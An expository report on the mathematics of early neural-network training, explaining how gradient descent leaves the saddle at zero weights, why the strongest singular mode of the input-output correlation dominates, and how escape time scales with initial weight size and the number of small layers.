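# How gradient descent escapes the first saddle and why one direction dominates early training

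## What is the saddle that training starts from?

A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to bring the outputs on a set of examples closer to the desired outputs, called targets. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. For numerical targets, the loss is usually squared error, which is half the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

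Practitioners usually draw the starting weights at random around zero. When these weights are very small, the network's output is close to zero for any input. The gradient is also close to zero, because the effect of a weight in one layer is proportional to the weights in the other layers. The loss barely changes for a while and then drops sharply. The nearby point where all the weights are exactly zero is a saddle, meaning that the gradient there is zero and the loss falls in some directions but not in others. Researchers study how gradient descent leaves this saddle, how long that takes, and what the network has learned by then.

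Most of the theory studies a continuous version of gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights θ by −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L. As η shrinks to zero, the sequence of steps becomes a smooth curve that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L, an equation called the gradient flow. The loss never rises along this curve. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys what mathematicians know about the gradient flow for networks without nonlinearities.

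### The smallest case

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, and let each unit simply pass on what it receives. Then f(x) = a·b·x, where a is the weight into the hidden unit and b the weight out of it. Scale the inputs so that x² averages one, and let c be the average of target times input. Multiplying out the squared error gives

L(a, b) = ½(ab − c)² + a constant.

The constant is the part of the targets that no multiple of x can fit, and we can drop it because it doesn't affect training. The network is redundant, since a single weight w = ab would represent the same function. With that single weight, the loss would be a parabola with one minimum and no saddle, so the saddle comes entirely from splitting one weight into two.

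The slopes are b(ab − c) with respect to a, and a(ab − c) with respect to b. Each contains the other weight as a factor, so both vanish at a = b = 0. The expansion of the loss shows what the surface looks like around that point:

L = ½c² − c·ab + ½a²b².

Close to zero, the fourth-order term ½a²b² is tiny beside the second-order term −c·ab. If c is positive, the loss along the line a = b = u is ½c² − cu² + ½u⁴, which falls as u moves away from zero until it reaches zero at u² = c. Along a = −b = u, the loss is ½c² + cu² + ½u⁴, which keeps rising as u moves away from zero. If c is negative, the loss instead rises along a = b and falls along a = −b before reaching zero. If c = 0, the network has nothing to learn, and the origin is not a saddle because the loss is just ½a²b², which is never lower than its value there.

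The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the same information in a form that also works for large networks. At the origin its rows are (0, −c) and (−c, 0). Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvector. The curvature is −c along (1, 1) and +c along (1, −1). A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards along that eigenvector.

The loss is nearly flat close to the saddle. With c = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the loss is 0.4999, compared with 0.5 at the saddle itself, and its slope with respect to each weight is about 0.01. At a = b = 0.5, that slope is 0.375. The weights can grow tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, while the loss only falls to about 0.49. The loss curve therefore has a plateau, a stretch of training during which the loss barely changes, even though the weights change a great deal relative to their size.

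Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) point out in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow, so every trajectory runs along a hyperbola in the (a, b) plane. For example, if training starts at a = 0.01 and b = −0.008, with c = 1, the weights have opposite signs. Their product must become positive to reach 1, and training first carries them closer to the saddle. Since a² − b² stays at 0.000036, the trajectory crosses b = 0 at a = 0.006, about half its original distance from the origin. After that, both weights grow, with the same sign, towards the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero.

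The exceptions are starting points exactly on the line a = −b, from which the flow runs straight into the saddle and stays there, as Wendin and Altafini show. A random starting point has probability zero of landing on that line. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves a more general result for smooth functions whose saddles all have a direction of negative curvature. From a random starting point, gradient descent with a small enough constant step almost surely does not end at a saddle, and either reaches a local minimum or decreases the function forever. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, which is the main question when the starting weights are small.

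### From two weights to two matrices

A two-layer linear network with many inputs, hidden units and outputs computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. The matrix W₁ holds the weights from inputs to hidden units, and W₂ those from hidden units to outputs. The number c becomes a matrix C, the input-output correlation matrix: the average over the data of the target vector times the transposed input vector, so that each entry records how strongly one output goes with one input. The squared error expands as before,

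L = ½⟨|y|²⟩ − tr(CᵀW₂W₁) + a fourth-order term,

where ⟨|y|²⟩ is the mean squared length of the targets, and the trace tr(…) amounts to multiplying C and W₂W₁ entry by entry and adding up. The correlations of the inputs among themselves appear only in the fourth-order term. They affect where training ends, but near the saddle they drop out. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, make this precise. If the weights start at a typical size ε, the initial scale, then the matrix that drives their growth equals C up to a correction of order ε².

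The singular value decomposition splits the second-order term into many copies of the scalar example. Like any matrix, C can be written as a sum, C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in which each v is a pattern over the inputs, each u is a pattern over the outputs, and the singular value s is the strength with which the two occur together. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output patterns. A mode is one pair of patterns together with its singular value. If a hidden unit has incoming weight a along a mode's v and outgoing weight b along its u, the two weights contribute −s·ab to the second-order term. The sum of these contributions over all modes and hidden units is the whole term.

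Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and two targets, y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = x₂. Then C is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, which are also its singular values. A network with one hidden unit has four weights, and its Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues −3, −1, 1 and 3. Each additional hidden unit adds the same four eigenvalues. The loss at the saddle is ½(3² + 1²) = 5, and the stronger mode accounts for 4.5 of it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tracks such a mode by its amplitude, uᵀW₂W₁v, which starts near zero and equals s once the network has learned the mode. The loss curves down most steeply along the mode with the largest s, and this difference in curvature lets that mode outgrow the others.

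Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?*, write out the general Hessian at the origin. For one hidden layer, the diagonal blocks are zero and the off-diagonal blocks consist of copies of the input-output correlations, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue whenever C is not zero. They use the standard definition of a strict saddle as one whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. A degenerate saddle, which much of the literature calls non-strict, has none, and its descent directions can be found only from third or higher derivatives. The Hessian alone is not enough to distinguish a degenerate saddle from a minimum. Wendin and Altafini give the example of x⁴/4, which has its minimum at zero even though its second derivative there is zero.

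### Which losses have this shape

In this report, a loss is quadratic-type if it meets two conditions. It must be squared error or another smooth loss, and when the weights are near zero, its leading weight-dependent term must be a quadratic form in the weights, meaning a sum of products of two weights with fixed coefficients. Squared error alone does not guarantee the quadratic form, which also depends on the network and the data.

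Zero is also a saddle for many other losses. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) allows any differentiable convex cost on the product of the weight matrices, provided the zero matrix does not minimise it. For two layers, the product W₂W₁ is quadratic in the weights, so expanding the cost to first order in the product gives a quadratic form in the weights, with the negative gradient of the cost at the zero matrix in place of C. For the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)), common for targets of +1 and −1, this negative gradient is half of C.

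Networks with nonlinear units can also start from such a saddle. The smooth activation tanh is nearly the identity for small arguments, so a two-layer tanh network with small weights behaves at first like a linear one. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) requires that C, the average of target times input, is not zero. If the target is x² and the inputs are distributed symmetrically about zero, C is zero and the quadratic term disappears. If the network also adds a trainable constant to its output, the slope of the loss with respect to that constant at zero is minus the mean target, so the origin is not a saddle unless that mean is zero. Subtracting the means from inputs and targets beforehand removes this problem. ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, do not quite meet the definition. Their leading term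 scales with the square of the weights, but the kink at zero keeps it from being a quadratic form with fixed coefficients.

With more than two layers, the saddle at the origin is degenerate. For three scalar layers, f(x) = a·b·d·x, the leading non-constant term in the loss is −c·abd. Because this is a product of three weights, every second derivative at the origin is zero. Jacot and colleagues note that, in general, the first L − 1 derivatives vanish at the origin of a linear network with L layers. Gradient descent therefore takes far longer to leave the saddle than with two layers at the same initial scale.

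However, the kind of saddle depends on how many layers start small. If d = 1 at the start and only a and b are near zero, the leading term is again −c·ab, which has a strict saddle at a = b = 0. Rawal and DeWeese find the same in deep networks with smooth activations, where how the escape time grows as ε shrinks depends on the number of layers that start at the small scale, not on the total depth. With a single small layer there is no saddle, since the slope with respect to a at a = 0, b = 1 is −c.

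The degree of the units matters in the same way. If a hidden unit squares its input and has a trainable outgoing weight v, its output is v(u·x)², which has three trainable factors even though the network has only two layers. Zhang and colleagues show that units then compete in early growth, instead of directions. If v is held constant, two trainable factors remain and the loss is quadratic-type again.

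The escape time is the first moment at which the weights, taken together as one long vector, reach a small length fixed in advance, as in the definition used by Jacot and colleagues. It can also be defined by the size of the output, but in either case the threshold must not depend on ε. The escape time then grows without limit as ε goes to zero, so at any fixed time, a network with small enough initial weights is still near the saddle.

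### Where the subject came from

Researchers understood the loss landscape of linear networks before they understood how gradient descent moves across it. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described every critical point of the squared error for two-layer linear networks. The minimum is unique, up to weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged, and every other critical point is a saddle. They accepted that gradient descent could get stuck at a saddle but thought it unlikely, based on simulations. In a related conference paper, Baldi added that saddles with lower loss are harder to escape because fewer directions lead down from them. By that measure, the saddle at zero is the easiest to escape, because it has the highest loss of any critical point. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, later proved that every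 local minimum is global in linear networks of any depth, and that deeper ones contain "bad" saddles, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

A plateau in a loss curve does not prove that a network is leaving the saddle at zero. The study of plateaus came from statistical physics, where Saad and Solla's 1995 paper *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* derived exact equations for a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network of the same kind from a stream of random examples. With three hidden units in each network, the error dropped quickly, stalled, and fell again only once each hidden unit had begun to copy a different unit of the target network. During the stall, all the hidden units played the same role. This state is also an unstable point, but it is not the saddle at zero, because the outgoing weights in this model are fixed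 at one and the incoming weights on the plateau are well away from zero.

Saxe and colleagues connected the two lines of work. They studied gradient flow in linear networks from small random weights and found the same long plateaus and sudden drops seen in nonlinear networks. They reduced the motion of each mode to the two-variable system in a and b, which they solved exactly, assuming that the starting weights were aligned with the modes of C and that the inputs were uncorrelated with each other.

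## Why does one direction outgrow the others?

Close to the saddle at zero, the gradient flow turns into a simple set of linear equations. Take one hidden unit of the two-layer linear network, with incoming weights w (one for each input) and outgoing weights z (one for each output). Under squared error these obey

dz/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)w,  dw/dt = (C − W₂W₁Σ)ᵀz,

where Σ is the average of each input vector times its own transpose, which records how the inputs correlate among themselves. The bracket is the part of the input-output correlation that the network does not yet reproduce. For weights of size ε it differs from C only by order ε², so the equations become

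dz/dt = Cw,  dw/dt = Cᵀz.

Each unit's equations no longer involve the other hidden units, so it evolves as if it were alone. If a and b are again its incoming and outgoing weights along a mode, then da/dt = s·b and db/dt = s·a. Adding the two equations shows that a + b grows as e^(st), and subtracting them shows that a − b shrinks as e^(−st). After a time of a few multiples of 1/s, the two weights are nearly equal and both grow as e^(st). Their product, the unit's contribution to the output along that mode, grows as e^(2st). Weights that lie outside every mode, such as those from an input uncorrelated with all the targets, keep their initial values.

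In the earlier example with a = 0.01, b = −0.008 and s = 1, the sum starts at 0.002 and the difference at 0.018. By time 1.1 the sum has tripled and the difference has fallen to a third, so both equal 0.006. At that moment b is zero and a is 0.006, the same crossing point that the hyperbola gave.

If two modes start at the same size, the ratio between their weights is e^((s₁ − s₂)t). Power iteration, a method for finding the top eigenvector of a matrix, uses the same effect. It repeatedly multiplies an arbitrary vector by the matrix and rescales the result, until the component with the largest eigenvalue is much larger than the others. Near the saddle, each step of gradient descent multiplies the growing component of a mode by 1 + ηs, where η is the step size. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe the gradient-flow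 version as a continuous form of power iteration. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, found that the first steps of gradient descent behave like power iteration in reconstructing a low-rank matrix from measurements.

Power iteration can run for as long as needed, but the linear phase of training ends once the weights are large enough that W₂W₁ is no longer negligible. The initial scale therefore limits how far ahead of the others the strongest mode can get.

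### The lead at the moment of escape

Suppose C has a single largest singular value s₁, strictly above the next one, s₂. The weights along the top mode start at about ε and reach size one at time log(1/ε)/s₁, where log is the natural logarithm. In the same time, the weights along the second mode grow from ε to

ε · e^(s₂ log(1/ε)/s₁) = ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

Zhang and colleagues prove this for the linear equations, with starting weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ε. When a unit's component along the top mode reaches order one, the rest of its weights, taken together, are almost surely of order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). The exponent depends only on the ratio of the singular values, so doubling all the targets would leave the lead unchanged, though it would halve the escape time.

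With ε = 0.001, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the exponent is 0.5 and the second component is about 0.03 when the first reaches one. Each mode's output is a product of two weights, so the second mode contributes only about a thousandth as much as the first. If s₂ is 1.8 instead, the exponent falls to 0.1 and the second component is about 0.5, so neither direction dominates. Smaller starting weights help very little in this case. Reducing the second component to 0.1 would require an ε near 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.01 when s₂ = 1.

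A network with one output is the easy case. Its C has a single row and therefore only one nonzero singular value, so s₂ is zero and the rest of the weights don't grow.

The theorem needs to be applied with care for two reasons. First, the constant hidden in "of order" depends in the proof on how the starting weights outside the top mode compare with those along it, and a wide input layer has many weights outside it. A unit with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit image, has starting weights of total length 0.028 when ε = 0.001. Nearly all of that stays unchanged, and it is about as large as the second mode in the example above. Second, the theorem follows the linear equations up to weights of order one, where the neglected term is no longer small. This problem is easier to deal with, because if we stop at a small fixed size δ instead, the second mode is behind the first by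 a factor (ε/δ)^(1 − s₂/s₁), so the exponent is unchanged.

### How the growth ends

Saxe and colleagues make three assumptions to follow a mode beyond the linear phase. First, the inputs are whitened, meaning a linear transformation has made them uncorrelated with unit variance, so Σ is the identity. Second, the weights are aligned, so each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to those of the other modes. Third, the weights are balanced, with a = b, where a and b now stand for the mode's total incoming and outgoing strength across all hidden units.

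Under these assumptions the modes don't interact. The amplitude of each is A = ab, and the product rule gives

dA/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab) = 2A(s − A).

If A starts at A₀, the solution is

A(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/A₀).

This is the logistic curve. While A is small, s − A is nearly s, and the amplitude grows as e^(2st), as in the linear equations. As A approaches s, the remaining error shrinks and the growth stops. The amplitude reaches half its final value at about t = log(s/A₀)/(2s). Going from a tenth to nine tenths of its final value takes 2.2/s, whatever A₀ is, so a smaller A₀ lengthens the plateau but doesn't make the drop that follows more gradual.

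With the same numbers as before (ε = 0.001, so A₀ = 10⁻⁶), the mode with s = 2 is half learned at time 3.6, and its main rise takes 1.1 units of time. The mode with s = 1 is half learned at time 6.9, and its amplitude at time 3.6 is only 0.0014. If the second mode had s = 1.8 instead, it would be half learned at time 4.0 and would already have a fifth of its final amplitude at time 3.6. The two rises would then overlap, and the loss curve would show one drop instead of two.

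Random starting weights violate the alignment assumption. Different modes then share directions in the hidden layer, and extra terms in the full equations push them apart, which delays learning somewhat. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters with 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 target features, and a hidden layer of 32 units. From small random weights, the modes of the linear network rose along curves close to the logistic ones. The modes of a tanh network did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the task. Corlouer and colleagues also found that modes appear in decreasing order of singular value in deeper linear networks whose weights start neither aligned nor balanced.

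*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how well the singular vectors of neighbouring layers match as larger networks train. It reports no alignment at the start, followed soon afterwards by a weak match among the strongest singular vectors, which then fades. These networks do not start near zero, so the finding does not count against the theory of small weights, but it does mean that we should not expect logistic curves from them.

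### Alignment before the loss falls

When the weights start small and random, the linear equations produce alignment, so it need not be assumed. The ratio between two modes is e^((s₁ − s₂)t), which does not depend on ε, so the weights turn towards the top mode in a time that depends only on C. Their size takes a time proportional to log(1/ε) to reach order one, and the loss hardly changes until then. If ε is small enough, the weights finish turning long before the loss falls.

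Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this effect silent alignment. They analysed a two-layer linear network with one output and whitened inputs. The weights align over a time of order 1/s, where s is the strength of the relation between input and target, and the loss falls at a time of order log(s/σ²)/s, where σ is the initial scale of the weights. Zhang and colleagues later extended the result to networks with several outputs. The theorem above includes the one-output case.

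The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly a small gradient step on one input changes the network's output on another. In the lazy regime, where the weights hardly move relative to their starting size, this kernel keeps its initial form. When training starts from small weights, the kernel changes shape early, gaining an extra term along the direction that predicts the target, and afterwards grows only in overall scale. The trained network then computes nearly the same function as kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Here that measure is the kernel at the end of training, which was learned from the data.

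Atanasov and colleagues also looked for the effect in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. Its kernel had aligned with the targets by about time 50, and the loss began to change at around time 300. A residual network, a deeper architecture in which some connections skip layers, showed the same order on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 photographs.

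Whitening matters because, for a linear target, C mixes the true coefficients with the correlations of the inputs, and the early weights follow C. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ and the inputs are uncorrelated, but x₁ has variance 4 and x₂ has variance 1. Then C is (4, 1), while the trained network must end up with weights proportional to (1, 1). The weights first align with (4, 1), then turn by about 31 degrees while the loss is falling. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Atanasov and colleagues varied the degree of whitening and found that as the inputs came closer to the raw images, the alignment kept changing while the loss fell. So the linear equations can correctly predict the first direction even when the final direction is different.

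With several outputs, keeping alignment and growth separate also requires the weakest mode to align before the strongest one is learned. For singular values of 2 and 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the weak mode takes about 1/0.1 = 10 units of time to align, but the strong mode is half learned at time 3.6, so the two stages overlap. As the initial scale shrinks in networks with more than two layers, alignment and growth slow down in the same way, though alignment still came first in simulations.

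### Silent alignment in large networks

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out the whole course of training for a network in which many modes take part at once. The numbers of inputs, hidden units, outputs and nonzero singular values of C all go to infinity in fixed proportion, and those singular values fill a continuous range that stays away from zero. The inputs are whitened. The outgoing weights start at exactly zero. Each hidden unit's incoming weights start as a random vector of length √(2ρ), perpendicular to those of every other unit, so the small parameter ρ corresponds to the square of the initial scale. These initial weights are not balanced in Saxe and colleagues' sense, but they are regular enough for the gradient flow to have an exact solution.

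At any fixed time, the weights follow the linear equations as ρ goes to zero. If a mode's outgoing weight starts at zero, its incoming weight grows as cosh(st), the average of e^(st) and e^(−st), and its outgoing weight grows as sinh(st), half the difference between them. The matrix W₂W₁ is then ρ times a matrix that doesn't depend on ρ, so reducing ρ shrinks the singular values of W₂W₁ without changing its singular vectors. W₂W₁ can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero when its singular vectors have already moved a fixed distance towards those of C.

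Martin and colleagues measure this as the distance between the subspace of input directions the network responds to at a given time and the subspace it responds to at the end of training. This distance can start above zero only if the network has fewer hidden units than inputs. With at least as many, this kind of start gives the prediction the singular vectors of C immediately. The output directions likewise span the right subspace from the first instant if there are more hidden units than nonzero singular values, because the outgoing weights start at zero and their first movement is C times the incoming weights.

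Learning follows later, at times proportional to log(1/ρ). Let r = t/log(1/ρ) be the time in these units. A mode with singular value s has grown by then to roughly

ρ·e^(2st) = ρ^(1 − 2sr).

As ρ goes to zero, this vanishes if s is below 1/(2r) and grows until it saturates if s is above 1/(2r). So at time r, a network with enough hidden units has learned all the singular values above the threshold 1/(2r) and none below it. The threshold falls over time, and the remaining loss comes entirely from the singular values still below it. With ρ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold passes s = 2 at time 3.5 and s = 1 at time 6.9, close to the times from the logistic curve. Li and colleagues had found the same timing for symmetric matrices, starting from weights already aligned with the target.

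This is another form of the ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) law. When the threshold passes s₁, r equals 1/(2s₁) and the amplitude of the second mode is ρ^(1 − s₂/s₁). Apart from constants, this amplitude is the square of the weight in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because ρ stands for ε² and an amplitude is a product of two weights.

Martin and colleagues simulated networks with 500 inputs, 500 outputs and 375 hidden units, where C had 275 nonzero singular values. They trained the networks by gradient descent with a small step size, for several values of ρ, and averaged over ten runs. When plotted against ordinary time, the alignment curves for different ρ fell onto the predicted curve, while the loss stayed at its initial value longer as ρ shrank. The loss curves came together when plotted against t/log(1/ρ) instead. In histograms at ρ = 10⁻⁸, the prediction's largest singular values left zero first. These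 results are good evidence that the infinite-size formulas work at a size people can train, at least for networks that meet the other assumptions.

Those assumptions restrict the theory to two-layer networks with whitened inputs and the special start. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to hold without whitening, because Σ drops out of the linear equations, but their proof relies on the exact solution, which requires whitening. Atanasov and colleagues' experiments suggest that alignment with C is plausible without whitening, but that there would no longer be a second stage in which only the amplitudes change. The theory also describes how the network fits the C of its training set, including any noise in that set.

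### When many singular values lie close together

The second component is ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), so the top mode's lead depends on the relative gap between the two singular values, 1 − s₂/s₁, multiplied by log(1/ε). The top mode leads by more than a factor of e (about 2.7) only if the relative gap exceeds 1/log(1/ε), which is 14% for ε = 0.001 and still 4% for ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Modes with singular values closer than this to the top one escape at roughly the same time as the top mode.

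When the largest singular values are exactly tied, the gap between them is zero, and no choice of initial scale will separate their modes. The tied modes grow at the same rate, so each hidden unit keeps whatever mixture of them it started with, and together they outgrow all the others. Zhang and colleagues show this in simulations with three modes whose singular values follow a power law. Flattening the power law shortened the plateaus between successive modes. With three equal singular values, only the first plateau remained, and the network then learned all three modes together.

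When C is large and its singular values have no gaps, many modes grow at nearly the same rate. With 500 singular values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the top two differ by 0.2%, so ε would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ to keep the second component at a tenth of the first. That is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. At ε = 0.001, about 70 modes would be within a factor of e of the largest mode when it escaped. A single dominant direction therefore requires a gap at the top of C's spectrum as well as small starting weights.

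Martin and colleagues find the same thing in the limit of infinite size. In a small network, the loss falls in steps, one for each singular value, and the network pauses near a new saddle before each step. As the number of modes grows, the steps merge into a smooth decline. Martin and colleagues set ρ to 10⁻⁴⁰ to show a sharp threshold moving through such a spectrum.

Closely spaced singular values also slow alignment. By time t, the linear dynamics separate only modes whose singular values differ by more than about 1/t. If a gap separates the top group of modes from the rest, the network learns the subspace they span exponentially fast. If singular values are dense around the group's cutoff, the modes near it remain mixed, and Martin and colleagues prove only that the squared error in the subspace falls at least as fast as 1/t. The same applies to a network with too few hidden units to learn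 every mode, because it has to separate the smallest singular value it can keep from the next one down. For that case they derive the exact rate, which is 1/t whenever the singular values are dense at the cutoff.

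## What does the scale of the initial weights decide?

Smaller initial weights give the strongest mode a larger lead, but they also lengthen the wait before the loss falls. In a two-layer network the extra wait is modest, because the escape time grows only as log(1/ε). When three or more layers start small, this time grows as a power of 1/ε and can make training impractical. The initial scale also determines whether there is a saddle to escape, since a network that starts with large weights can fit its data while hardly moving them.

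### How long the plateau lasts

Consider a chain of scalar layers, f(x) = w₁w₂…w_L·x, whose input has unit variance. Let Γ be the average of target times input, and take it to be positive. The first r weights start at ε, and the others start at ordinary sizes, with a positive product κ. The slope of the loss with respect to any one weight contains all the other weights as factors. If the small weights share a common value w, the gradient flow is therefore

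dw/dt = κ(Γ − κw^r)w^(r−1).

While w is small, κw^r is negligible beside Γ, which leaves

dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1).

Integrating this equation gives the time that w takes to grow from ε to a fixed threshold ϑ. The last two columns show this time for ϑ = 0.1 and κΓ = 1.

| Small layers | Escape time × κΓ | Growth as ε → 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | ϑ − ε | constant | 0.09 | 0.10 |
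| r = 2 | log(ϑ/ε) | log(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| r = 3 | 1/ε − 1/ϑ | 1/ε | 90 | 990 |
| r = 4 | (1/ε² − 1/ϑ²)/2 | 1/ε² | 4,950 | 499,950 |

These are times along the gradient flow. With a step size of 0.01, an escape time of 4,950 means 495,000 steps of gradient descent.

For r = 4, half of the 4,950 time units pass while the weight grows from 0.01 to 0.014. Growth is quick once the weight is a few times its starting size, so the threshold ϑ has little effect on the escape time. Doubling ϑ to 0.2 adds less than 1% for r = 4, compared with 30% for r = 2. Halving ε, however, makes the escape time for r = 4 about four times as long.

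The larger weights hardly change during this time. The difference between the squares of any two weights in the chain stays constant, as a² − b² did in the smallest network. So when the small weights have grown tenfold to 0.1, a weight that started at 1 has reached only 1.005.

Jacot and colleagues found the same logarithmic and power laws in deep linear networks where every layer starts small, with the number of layers L in place of r. They also studied the path of the escape when C has a single largest singular value. As ε goes to zero, the escape follows the path of a network with one hidden unit per layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. They proved that this happens with probability one for two or three layers. For deeper networks they proved only that the probability is at least one half, because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected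 to it. They conjecture that the probability is one for deeper networks too.

### The same law in nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese proved that the three cases carry over to fully connected networks with smooth activations. Their networks have one output and train by gradient flow on squared error. The activation must be zero at zero and have a positive slope there, as is true of tanh and of GELU and SiLU, two smooth variants of ReLU. If the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at scale one, the escape time is of order 1/Γ for r = 1, log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r of three or more. Γ = ‖E[yx]‖ is the length of the vector of correlations between the target y and the inputs x. With one output, Γ is the only nonzero singular value of C.

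Total depth, width and activation function affect only the constant factor, so a ten-layer network in which two layers start small follows the same logarithmic law as a two-layer network.

The scalar calculation assumed that the small weights stay equal. Linear networks come close to this because gradient flow conserves the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers. Increasing a linear unit's incoming weights by 1% has the same effect on the output as increasing its outgoing weights by 1%, so the two layers gain squared weight at the same rate. For a unit with activation σ and input z, the two effects differ by an amount proportional to zσ′(z) − σ(z). For tanh, this expression is about −⅔z³ when z is small. It equals −0.0007 at z = 0.1 and −0.34 at z = 1. Rawal and DeWeese call this an approximate balance law and prove that the accumulated error stays small until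 the escape. A matrix version of the law also controls directions, so growth in the first layer carries over to the other small layers.

After that, the network reduces to two numbers: the strength of the first layer's response to the direction E[yx], and the overlap between the network's output and the linear part of the target. The response grows at a rate set by the overlap, and the overlap grows faster as the response gets stronger. Eliminating the overlap gives back the scalar equation, up to constants.

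The proof applies only under two conditions. First, the overlap must start out positive and not much smaller than ε^r. Reversing the sign of the last layer reverses the sign of the overlap, so if the starting weights are symmetric around zero, half of all random draws give a negative overlap and so fail this condition. A two-layer network with a negative overlap first moves closer to the saddle, as in the example with a = 0.01 and b = −0.008. The theorem does not give an escape time for such networks. Second, the threshold ϑ must be low enough to keep every unit in its nearly linear range. For a tanh network with d uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, ϑ must be well below 1/d, and ε must be smaller still.

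The law also requires Γ to be positive. If Γ is zero, any escape depends on higher-order terms and takes a different time.

### Several features, one escape

Rawal and DeWeese consider targets that are sums of several nonlinear features, each depending on one input direction. Each feature contributes a vector to E[yx], so features can reinforce or cancel one another. With uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, two equally strong features at right angles give a Γ 1.41 times that of either one alone. If they point in nearly opposite directions, at 170 degrees, the factor is 0.17, and the escape takes about eight times as long as at right angles, even though neither feature is weaker.

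Correlated inputs and inputs with unequal variances also matter. Take two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 0.01, and a feature that depends on their sum. If we rescale the feature to unit variance, its correlation vector has length 0.995, almost the same as for the first input alone, even though the inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.71 along the diagonal. The network responds to the feature through the high-variance input, so the first direction it learns points toward that input.

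With a single output, all the features leave the saddle together. In the earlier example with two outputs, y₁ = 3x₁ and y₂ = x₂, the matrix C had singular values 3 and 1. A two-layer linear network with balanced, aligned weights at ε = 0.001 learns half of the first mode by time 2.5 and half of the second by time 6.9. If the two outputs are added into one, y = 3x₁ + x₂, then C is the row (3, 1), whose only singular value is 3.16, and the network learns half of each coefficient by time 2.4. Rawal and DeWeese prove the corresponding result for deep nonlinear networks. During the escape, the overlaps with the different features grow in fixed proportions, which depend on the target and the inputs but not on the starting weights. This applies only to the linear part of each feature, and only up to the escape. The nonlinear parts may well appear later, in stages.

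Growth along this one direction can remove only part of the loss. For the earlier target x₁ + x₂, with input variances 4 and 1, the best multiple of the escape direction removes 89% of the loss.

### How well the predictions hold

Rawal and DeWeese tested the dependence on ε in tanh networks with r small layers, for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the constant factor at the smallest ε, then used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched the measured times over 12 random starts. They also compared tanh, GELU and SiLU at r = 4. For all three, the fitted constant changed by about 3% when the starting scale was 40% of the threshold, and by just under 10% when it was 60%, where there is little reason to expect the small-ε theory to hold.

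To test the dependence on Γ, they compared five measures of signal strength over 18 combinations of features and input covariances. Predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average. Three measures that combined the features' strengths but ignored their angles were off by 38% to 49%. This is convincing evidence that the network responds to the vector sum.

Rawal and DeWeese then computed Γ from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images paired with various targets, including the class labels. After calibrating the constant on a single MNIST condition, they could predict escape times on both datasets. The predictions also held when they replaced gradient flow with ordinary gradient descent and with mini-batches. They used real images but deliberately shrank the starting weights. These experiments support the scaling with ε and Γ, but since each comparison begins by fitting a constant, they don't show that anyone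 could predict the absolute length of a plateau in advance.

### Why general theorems about saddles miss the plateau

The theorem in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* rules out ending at a strict saddle but doesn't limit the escape time. That time depends on how far the start is from the set of points that lead into the saddle. The saddle itself is in this set, so a start at scale ε is within order ε of the set. The theorem doesn't apply when r is three or more, because the saddle at zero then has no negative eigenvalue.

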